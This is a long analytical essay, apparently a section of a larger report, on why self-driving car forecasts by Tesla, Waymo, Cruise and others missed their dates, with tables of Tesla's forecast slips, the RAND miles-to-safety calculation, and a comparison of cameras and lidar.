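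On 10 August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

A crash on 2 October ended the service. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

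Cruise's handling of the crash did as much damage as the crash itself. The next day, its staff showed regulators a video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Kyle Vogt, by then its chief executive, resigned in November, and in December Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later it admitted filing a false report with the federal safety regulator and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

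Cruise spent 2024 driving in a few cities with people at the wheel again. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, saying that expanding it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The crash left Cruise without a driverless service for more than a year while Waymo was growing, but it does not explain why Cruise missed its 2019 target, and General Motors did not give it as the reason for leaving.

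### Baidu, Zoox and Aurora

Baidu, the Chinese search company, said in April 2017 that it would gradually introduce fully autonomous driving on highways and open city roads by the end of 2020. By then it was carrying passengers in several Chinese cities with safety staff on board. In August 2022 it received permission to sell rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, so robotaxi use has grown in China as well as the United States since 2022.

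Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, designed a taxi with no steering wheel and seats that face each other. It had planned to open that year but didn't launch until September 2025, when it opened in Las Vegas (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) with free rides.

Urmson left Google in 2016 and co-founded Aurora, which told investors in 2021 that it would launch driverless trucks in late 2023. Trucks looked like an easier problem than cars because they spend most of their time on highways. Aurora moved the date to the end of 2024, then to April 2025, when it began running a driverless truck between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed to put an observer there but said the observer would not drive.

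### Waymo's service in late 2026

Waymo is the clearest case of a firm that delivered late. By its own count, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so its cars were driving about a million miles every two days. Most of the miles are recent. Waymo's *First million rider-only miles* (2023), which analysed the company's first million driverless miles, came out more than ten years after Brin's forecast. The 271.3 million total is slightly too low because it covers only the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

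Many of these miles, which Waymo calls "rider-only", are driven without a rider. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed state data and found that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were empty, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. The cars drove 18 per cent further but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas. Empty miles still count as unsupervised driving, but counting them overstates how much the public uses the service.

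The same data show how often Waymo's cars need remote assistance, which the company would not tell Senator Markey. In California they needed it 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 206 miles and four times per hundred rides. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter. Waymo's cars can therefore usually finish a trip without help, but the fleet still needs people on call.

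eWeek reported that Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that at that pace they would probably reach a million by early 2026. Growth then slowed. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, and Sacra, a private research firm, put the figure at more than 500,000 in early November. That is about 71,000 a day, or 7 per cent of the million daily trips that Waymo described in 2018. Most of the rides are in California. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 a week there in September, a record, after a weak summer in which it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

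Sources disagree about how many cities Waymo serves. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 in September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported 15 at the end of October, but Sacra still reported 14 a few days later. The sources may count cities with restricted access differently. Waymo often admits people from a waiting list first, as it did in Dallas and Houston from February 2026, and opens the service to everyone some months later.

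Brin also predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be "far safer than human-driven cars", and this has turned out better than any other promise in the table above. Waymo's figures support him. Over the 271 million miles, its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars also had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury. Waymo did this analysis itself, and its human benchmarks leave out freeways, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the list, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

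### How Waymo gives dates now

Until 2018, Waymo forecast when a driverless service would exist. Since then it has mostly forecast when and where its existing service will open next, usually about a year ahead. It said in 2024 that it would open in Miami in 2026, and did so that January. It often gives no date for opening to the public. In July 2026 Waymo wrote of Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, "we expect to welcome the public soon". Three of the four opened to their first public riders eight weeks later, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone could ride in San Diego and Tampa.

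Waymo has made less progress on its larger targets. Hong reports that when Waymo raised money in February 2026, it said the funds would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. It was then in six metropolitan areas and has since added about nine, none of them abroad. But Pulse 2.0's *Waymo Confirms $16 Billion Round At $126 Billion Valuation* describes a plan to "lay the groundwork" in those cities. Waymo can claim success by that wording, because it lists 15 more US cities as "up next" and is preparing several overseas. Waymo also said it aims for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and in early November it was at about half that.

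Some of Waymo's targets reach the public only through leaks. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that the company intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from 4,000. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that it wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would double the fleet in ten weeks. Waymo's 2018 Jaguar order was for up to 20,000 cars, so if it meets the 2027 target, it will reach that fleet size about five years late.

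### Why some firms quit and others kept going

Technical progress alone does not explain which companies survived. In August 2023 Cruise was running up to 300 driverless cars in San Francisco at night, and Waymo had about 250 in the city. Serious crashes do not explain it either, since Lyft and Ford left the field without having one.

The firms that quit all had another business to protect. Uber gave up its self-driving unit while cutting costs during the pandemic, and Lyft sold its own while trying to become profitable. Ford and General Motors could move their self-driving engineers to features for cars they were already selling. Both have since set 2028 as the date for an easier goal, Level 3 driving on highways. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could afford to wait. Hong reports that the division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million,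 while Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion.

Tesla kept renewing its dates because missing one did not force it to decide whether to keep funding the work. Customers had already paid for the cars that carried its unfinished software, and they could use it under supervision. In 2021, Ford's promised taxi still did not exist, and the company had to decide whether to keep paying for it.

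A forecast can still be useful after its date is pushed back. Aurora postponed its deadline twice, then put a truck on the road with nobody at the wheel sixteen months after the original date. Musk has repeatedly predicted since 2014 that Tesla owners will be able to sleep while the car drives, but they still have to stay awake.

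## How wrong were the dates, and did outsiders do better?

Aurora's first driverless truck came sixteen months late, and a Tesla that lets its driver sleep is already years overdue. Two measurements make such cases comparable. The **stated horizon** is the time from a forecast to the date it names. The **slip** is the time from that named date to the event, or to today (5 December 2026) if the event has not happened.

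CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes a reader who counted nine years from Musk's 2016 forecast of a coast-to-coast drive to a trip that roughly matched it. Musk had forecast the drive about fourteen months ahead, so it was about eight years late.

### Fifteen Tesla forecasts

The table applies both measures to fifteen forecasts that a Tesla would drive without supervision. Each deadline is the last day the forecast's wording allows, so "this year" means 31 December and "about two years" means two full years. A plus sign marks a slip that is still growing.

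| Forecast made | What a Tesla would do | Date named | Horizon (months) | Slip (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Drive with complete autonomy | December 2017 | 24 | 9.0+ |
| January 2016 | Cross the country alone to meet its owner | January 2018 | 24 | 8.9+ |
| June 2016 | Drive with complete autonomy | June 2018 | 24 | 8.5+ |
| April 2017 | Let its driver sleep | April 2019 | 24 | 7.6+ |
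| March 2018 | Handle "all modes of driving" | December 2019 | 22 | 6.9+ |
| February 2019 | Let its driver sleep | December 2020 | 22 | 5.9+ |
| April 2019 | Let its driver stop paying attention | June 2020 | 14 | 6.4+ |
| July 2020 | Have the basics of Level 5 | December 2020 | 6 | 5.9+ |
| January 2021 | Drive itself more reliably than a person | December 2021 | 11 | 4.9+ |
| April 2022 | Match or beat human ability | December 2022 | 9 | 3.9+ |
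| July 2023 | Reach Level 4 or 5 | December 2023 | 6 | 2.9+ |
| October 2024 | Drive unsupervised in Texas and California | December 2025 | 14 | 0.1 in Texas, 0.9+ in California |
| January 2025 | Carry paying passengers in Austin with no one else in the car | June 2025 | 5 | 0.6 |
| July 2025 | Drive its owner unsupervised in some areas | December 2025 | 5 | 0.9+ |
| October 2026 | Drive unsupervised inside Tesla's robotaxi zones, if a customer owns it | June 2027 | 8 | Not yet due |

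Some of these entries involve a choice. On 19 February 2019 Musk gave two dates, the end of that year for the technology, as Newcomb (2019) reported in *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up*, and the end of 2020 for sleeping at the wheel. The table uses the later, more lenient date. It gives the Austin forecast of January 2025 a slip of seven months because Tesla's safety statistics for driverless rides begin on 22 January 2026, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The slip of about fourteen months for the whole Austin fleet is based on two weeks of observations by the tracking site RobotaxiTracker, which IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reported in August.

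Tesla's forecasts always put self-driving between five months and two years away. In December 2015, Musk said it was two years away (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). In October 2026, Elluswamy said "somewhere around Q2 next year", which was eight months away (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). The median horizon was fourteen months. Fourteen of the forecasts have come due, and their median slip is 5.9 years, about five times as long. If the first Austin rides without an employee counted as fulfilling every forecast on the list, as a defender of Tesla could argue, the median slip would be about five years.

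The slips get smaller down the table mostly because the later forecasts have had less time to be late. A forecast for December 2025, for example, cannot yet be more than a year late. The Austin forecast is a real improvement, because its slip is short and can no longer grow. But it also promised much less than the others, since it covered only a few cars that Tesla owned and maintained, in part of one city.

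### Why the dates did not converge

Suppose we plot the forecasts with the date of the statement, *t*, on the horizontal axis and the promised date, *p*, on the vertical axis. A straight line through the points has the form *p* = *a* + *bt*, where the slope *b* is the number of years the promised date moves for each year that passes. If *b* is 0, the forecaster names the same date every time, and the wait shortens by a year every year. If *b* is 1, the promised date moves a year later every year, so the wait stays the same length.

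An ordinary least-squares fit to the fifteen forecasts gives a slope of 0.85, so the promised date moved about ten months later with each year that passed. The other two months mostly reflect a change in Musk's habits rather than progress towards the goal. Until 2017 he usually said "two years", and from 2020 he usually said "this year". A fit to the eight forecasts since July 2020 gives a slope of 0.99. The starting point makes little difference, since adding Musk's three-year forecast of October 2015 only lowers the overall slope to 0.83.

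A forecaster who learned from missing the first deadline badly would conclude that the problem was harder than they had thought and allow more time for what remained. Their promised date would move by more than a year per year for a while, giving a slope above 1. As the work neared completion, the date would stop moving and the slope would fall towards 0. Over a long series, an unbiased forecaster should bring the date forward about as often as they push it back, because they would already have allowed for any delay they could predict, so their slope would average about 0. Musk instead allowed less time after he missed his dates for 2017 to 2019.

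Musk's dates for regulatory approval slipped in the same way. In January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's supervised software in February. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, he hoped for both approvals by the end of that month, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). The expected date had slipped ten months in just over ten months. Regulators control that date, so the fact that it slips about a month for every month that passes does not by itself prove that the engineering is behind. Musk also gave no start date at the meeting for letting owners add their cars to the taxi fleet, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

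### Was Musk late with everything?

Musk's self-driving dates might just reflect a general habit of optimism. A list published by Hudson Labs (2026) allows a partial check. It gives a deadline and a verdict for each of 151 predictions he made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. The count below covers the first 47, made through January 2022, nearly all of which have come due.

Eleven of the 47 predictions concern autonomy or robotaxis, and one of those came true on time. On 12 October 2020 Musk said that Tesla would release a limited beta of Full Self-Driving eight days later, and it did. Three of the 36 predictions on other matters can't be judged, because two have deadlines around 2030 and one depends on a production figure that Tesla never published. Seven of the remaining 33 came true on time, including the start of Model Y production and volume production in Shanghai.

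Musk's success rate was 9 per cent for autonomy and 21 per cent for everything else, but the samples are small. If the eight successes had fallen at random among the 44 predictions with a verdict, autonomy would have had at most one about a third of the time. So the success rates do not show that Musk was worse at forecasting autonomy than other things, and the slips in his dates are better evidence on that question.

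| Prediction | Deadline | Arrived | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deliveries of the refreshed Model S | May 2021 | June 2021 | 10 days |
| European factory in operation | End of 2021 | March 2022 | 3 months |
| Tesla Insurance | May 2019 | August 2019 | 3 months |
| Model S Plaid | End of 2020 | June 2021 | 5 months |
| Battery Day, an investor event | March 2020 | September 2020 | 6 months |
| Cybertruck production | End of 2021 | November 2023 | 23 months |
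| Robotaxis in some markets | End of 2021 | June 2025, with safety monitors | 42 months |

Twelve of the predictions on other matters missed their date but came true later. The median delay was five months, and ten were no more than seven months late. Musk missed ten predictions about autonomy. Hudson Labs gives an outcome date for only one of these, the robotaxis in the last row, and the other nine were all due by the end of 2021. His autonomy dates were usually too early by years, compared with months for his factory and car dates.

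His optimism extended beyond software. He aimed for 1,000 Solar Roofs a week by the end of 2020, but Tesla averaged roughly 32 a week in its best quarter. He announced a Cybertruck at $39,900, but the cheapest version cost $60,990 when it arrived. Misses like these can't be measured as delays, so the median delay of five months leaves out some of his worst misses.

The list has other weaknesses. Hudson Labs chose which predictions to include, and it sells research tools, so the list also advertises its product. The company scored strictly, counting the forecast of more than 500,000 deliveries in 2020 as a miss when Tesla delivered 499,550 cars. It judged "feature complete" software by whether the car could drive unsupervised, which is a harder test than the phrase implies. It included three dates for Battery Day, so one late event produced three misses. It classified a prediction of a fully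 autonomous $25,000 car under affordable vehicles, and moving that prediction to autonomy would change the totals to 1 in 12 and 7 in 32.

Repetition affects the fifteen forecasts in the first table too. Musk kept misjudging the difficulty of driving for a decade, so the forecasts are closer to one repeated error than to fifteen independent ones.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has worked on AI since 1976 and has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published a set of predictions with dates and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he recalls that many readers thought the predictions very pessimistic, but he concludes after eight years that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

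Brooks's best call on self-driving was that driverless taxis would not serve ten major US cities before 2025. Waymo was in three at the start of 2025 and passed ten during 2026. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he declared that prediction correct about eighteen months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had reached 14 or 15 cities by the autumn of 2026, so it would now have to more than triple to reach 50. He will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

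Brooks was far too pessimistic about a taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major city, which he predicted would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. His error was nearly as large as the biggest slip in Musk's table, but in the opposite direction.

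He does not count it as a plain error, because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice and he meant cars that needed no such help. He has since relaxed that condition for the fifty-city prediction, which makes that prediction easier to prove wrong. The same relaxed condition would also count against his forecast that even a restricted driverless taxi would arrive no earlier than 2021, because Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020.

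A "no earlier than" forecast also can't be proved wrong by an event that comes late or never. Someone who said "no earlier than 2100" about every invention would rarely be wrong, but the forecasts would be useless. Brooks took more risk with a few predictions that something would happen by a given date, such as that some city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031. He now says that prediction is in grave danger of failing.

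He also keeps a list of twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late. His strict definition of "driverless" also affects that count. He was much less accurate about Tesla. On 1 January 2026 he wrote that the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". Eight months later, paying passengers were riding in Cybercabs in Austin.

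### Bets, markets and crowds

Outsiders did well when the deadline was close and the question was yes or no. In March 2019 the technology columnist Cringely (2019) correctly predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive that year, despite Musk's claims. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate probabilities, *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021) asked whether this would happen by the end of 2021. The 122 forecasters settled on 1 per cent, though Musk had forecast success that year. They had an advantage over him because the question opened in May and closed only two months before the deadline.

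A late price in a betting market is even weaker evidence of foresight. By 30 June 2025, people had bet $7.2 million on Polymarket, a prediction market, over whether Tesla would launch its robotaxi service by the end of June. The service had been running for eight days, yet Fortune (2025) reported that the odds of it meeting the market's criteria were close to zero. Traders already knew what Tesla had released, so by then they were betting on whether it counted as a launch.

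On questions with longer horizons, crowds could be as wrong as Musk. Anthony (2017) asked Metaculus *When will the first driverless cargo truck make a cross-USA trip?*, and 232 forecasters collectively predicted June 2020. The question closed in June 2018, so they were forecasting two years ahead, as Musk was in that period. Metaculus records the result as 1 January 2025, which is probably just the last date the question allowed. Even Aurora's driverless runs within Texas had not begun by then, so the crowd's date was at least four and a half years too early. None of these forecasters was selling cars, so a commercial motive cannot fully explain why predictions were too early.

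Professional analysts were optimistic as well. In 2016 the consultancy McKinsey suggested that up to 15 per cent of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX forecast that by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving the technology, fleets of self-driving electric cars would supply 95 per cent of the miles Americans travel by car. Waymo's cars now drive about 200 million miles a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the roughly 3 trillion that Americans drive.

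Forecasting tournaments mostly avoided such distant dates. Good Judgment (2018), a company that runs them, included eight questions on autonomous vehicles in a challenge that closed in August 2018. The questions, on topics such as regulation, accident levels in California and the lawsuit between Waymo and Uber, could be settled from public sources during the challenge. That made them possible to score, but they did not test whether anyone can predict when a technology will arrive.

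National Review described a public bet from around 2010 between two writers, Ryan Avent and Tim Lee. Avent thought that self-driving cars would be ready before his infant daughter turned 16 in 2026, so she would never need to learn to drive. Lee doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. Lee was right about cars that people can buy. But the bet was about whether self-driving cars would be "widely available" to people without a licence, and Avent could at least argue that they are, because anyone can hail a Waymo in some US cities.

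*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes a later bet with tighter terms. The blogger codinghorror bet the game programmer John Carmack $10,000, for charity, that Level 5 cars will not be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. The cars must handle all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, so Waymo's geofenced service would not win the bet for Carmack.

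Some outsiders remain optimistic about Tesla in the longer term. Metaculus' *Long Bets series* (2022) asks whether, by January 2037, Tesla will be the first company with a million Level 4 cars that can use over 90 per cent of public roads in the contiguous United States. The 37 people who answered gave this a 60 per cent chance. That deadline is sixteen years after the one Musk set for a million robotaxis.

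## Why did self-driving take longer than promised?

Forecasters with no commercial stake were also too optimistic, and much of the delay came from the difficulty of the problem. A car that drives well almost all the time is far easier to build than one that needs no supervision, and telling the two apart takes a very long time on the road.

### Rare situations

Most driving is routine, and software can learn it fairly quickly. The hard part is handling rare situations, because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each happens once in 100 million miles. A driver would probably never meet any particular one, but would meet some odd event about every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for an American motorist. Waymo's fleet, which drove roughly 560,000 miles a day in the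 spring of 2026, would meet about 56 a day.

Engineers would struggle to list in advance the situations that self-driving cars actually face. Cruise's software misjudged a collision with a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into the Cruise car's path. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet.

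The article's survey of crash reports found 78 Waymo crashes in seven months that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, which works out to at most one such crash per 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a company with a small fleet could wait a year or more for one serious crash to learn from.

Demonstrations are usually too short to include rare events. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, if crashes came at random, it would complete about 97 out of 100 ten-mile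 demonstrations without crashing. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, so these results are weak evidence about Waymo or Tesla.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a friend at Waymo had given him a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that the car drove perfectly. At the time, he thought the technology was very close. He now says demonstrations leave him "extremely unimpressed", and points out that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986.

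Karpathy calls the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines". A system has one nine if it works 90 per cent of the time, two at 99 per cent and three at 99.9 per cent. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, so going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes as much work as getting to 90 per cent did. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. Autoware crashed 1,000 times as often as a person, which is a gap of three nines. At Tesla's pace, closing that gap would take another five to seven and a half years.

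This is an engineer's impression, and Karpathy was not sure of the count. Each nine might even take more work than the last. Suppose a car has a long list of faults, and the second most common causes a quarter as many failures as the first, the third a ninth as many, and so on. Fixing the top ten faults leaves about 6 per cent of the failures. Getting down to 0.6 per cent takes a hundred fixes in total, and 0.06 per cent takes a thousand. In that case, the work for each nine stays the same only if engineers become ten times as efficient each time, for example by retraining a neural network so that one change removes many faults.

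Patel raised another common explanation with Karpathy, that much of the decade went on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. If so, progress was slow because the right methods did not exist yet, and it should now speed up. Waymo's expansion from about six metropolitan areas to 14 or 15 during 2026 fits that account. Karpathy was not fully convinced, and he objected to saying that self-driving "took" a decade because he did not consider it finished. He said that Waymo had very few cars and that they were not yet economical. He also suspected that remote staff were more involved than passengers realised, though he admitted he did not know the details of Waymo's system. The Californian figure of one request for help every 206 miles suggests he was right that the cars depend on remote staff, but it does not show that those staff steer them.

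The march of nines is long in driving because mistakes can kill. A film recommender can go on sale at 90% reliability, or one nine, but a car without a supervisor needs many more nines, and its maker has to know that the car has reached them.

### How many miles prove a car safe?

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has a death rate of *F* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*). For 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent, or one in twenty, when *F* is the human rate:

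*n* = ln(20) / *F* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

At a rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have about a one in twenty chance of having none. Self-driving cars would therefore have to drive about that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was lower. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years. At the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 250 million miles.

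This is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the rate properly, and to show that a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers is safer.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, if there are no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
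| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a fleet 20 per cent safer than people is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one contributor questioned the RAND paper's assumption of a 100-car fleet. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Tesla's customers have driven more than 10 billion miles on Full Self-Driving, but only while supervising it.

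*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defended the calculation in the same discussion and named its main assumption, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Self-driving software changes constantly, so a strict statistician would restart the count of miles with every release, and no company would ever finish. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which gives it enough data to analyse but assumes that a new version is not much worse than the old ones.

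The need for so many miles slows deployment even when the software is good. A company needs driverless miles to show that its cars are safe, but it can't responsibly put many driverless cars on the road without some assurance that they are. So it starts with a few cars, waits, and adds more. If 400 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would take almost 19 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet in the spring of 2026 could do it in about sixteen months, but Waymo had spent more than five years building up to that size. Waymo says its 271.3 million miles are still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths.

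Less serious crashes are more common, so data on them can show much sooner whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, especially if the difference is large. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers can show that it is safer within ten million miles, whereas a fleet with only 20 per cent fewer needs more than a hundred million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes how this worked for Waymo. A 2024 paper by Kusano and colleagues found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. By 56.7 million miles there was enough data to compare eleven types of crash separately, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

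Kusano works for Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has independently studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. For the second type, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not do the same for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

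Fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had reservations because Waymo's cars keep to urban roads it has already mapped and because catastrophic crashes are rare. Still, the injury figures are the best early evidence. The first appeared about four years after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, so even the leading company expanded for years without statistical proof that its cars were safer.

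### Projecting early progress forward

If each extra nine of reliability takes the same time, someone watching the work could keep expecting it to end soon. Suppose a car finishes 90 per cent of its trips without help, and two years later it finishes 99 per cent. It has gained nine percentage points and has one to go, so at that rate it will be perfect in under three months. After another two years, it finishes 99.9 per cent. It has gained 0.9 points and has 0.1 to go, so at the new rate it will again be perfect in under three months. This calculation will give the same forecast after every additional nine.

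The mistake is to project the success rate in a straight line when failures shrink by a constant factor. Early progress makes this worse because engineers fix the common faults first, so each fix produces a visible improvement. A passenger who had to take over five times on last year's drive and once on this year's will expect none next year. Musk tested his company's software in his own car, and his forecasts after 2020 followed this pattern, always putting the goal about a year away or less.

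Elon Musk partly understood the problem. In a TED interview in April 2022, he said that progress on self-driving had repeatedly climbed quickly and then flattened out, and that the field had produced an unusual number of false dawns. In the same interview he predicted success that year, evidently because he thought progress would not flatten out again first.

Musk's 2017 forecast can be checked against Karpathy's rule. Musk said that one crash in a thousand trips was not good enough to sleep through, and that Tesla would solve this in about two years. Take a trip as ten miles, and suppose generously that Tesla had already reached one crash per thousand trips, or one per 10,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. That is about 53 times as far, a gap of 1.7 nines. At Tesla's pace under Karpathy, closing that gap would take three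 to four years.

### Cameras or lidar?

Tesla and Waymo also disagree about what equipment a self-driving car needs. Waymo combines cameras with radar, lidar and detailed maps that it makes in advance. Tesla's system used to have radar too, but the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes Full Self-Driving as relying "exclusively on vision-based cameras", according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

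The case for cameras rests mostly on cost and scale. They are cheap enough to fit to every car, so each car Tesla sells can collect footage and might one day become a robotaxi through a software update. People drive with their eyes, which suggests that pictures contain enough information. And a system that does not depend on a prepared map could in principle work on any road. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). Karpathy, who is not a neutral judge because he helped build Tesla's system, told Patel that using many sensors gave Waymo its early start but that Tesla's strategy was more scalable.

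Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that cameras alone cannot support full autonomy, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, while a camera system has to infer distance from images. A second sensor can also catch what the first misses. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million, which would add four nines of reliability without improving either sensor. The real gain is smaller because their errors are partly related. Thick fog blinds both, and the same software may misread data from both.

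The best evidence against Tesla's approach comes from a federal investigation that began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA (2026) reported in March that Tesla's software had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or had warned the driver only just before the crash. In every crash it described, the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency then moved the case, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July it was still asking Tesla for information. The investigation concerns cars with drivers and does not compare them with cars that have lidar, but a different kind of sensor ought to help in these conditions.

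Tesla, however, has been running cars without drivers or lidar since January 2026, so cameras can support some unsupervised driving. It is less clear how safe that driving is. In July, Teslarati relayed the company's statement that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without any incidents. By the RAND method, that record shows only that their crash rate is below about one per 127,000 miles, which is four times the human rate. Tesla's total had reached nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which would be enough for a first comparison with people only if there had been no reportable crashes.

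Waymo opened driverless rides to the public more than five years before Tesla carried its first passengers without an employee on board, which favours Dolgov's side of the argument. The comparison is imperfect because Google started years earlier and Tesla was trying to write software for cars it had already sold, some with computers that proved too weak. Waymo's cars were also expensive, which helps to explain why its fleet stayed small for so long. Karpathy said that the company had reached the future early by making it uneconomical. The cost argument for cameras is now weaker, because Chinese manufacturers sell lidar units for cars for a few hundred dollars.

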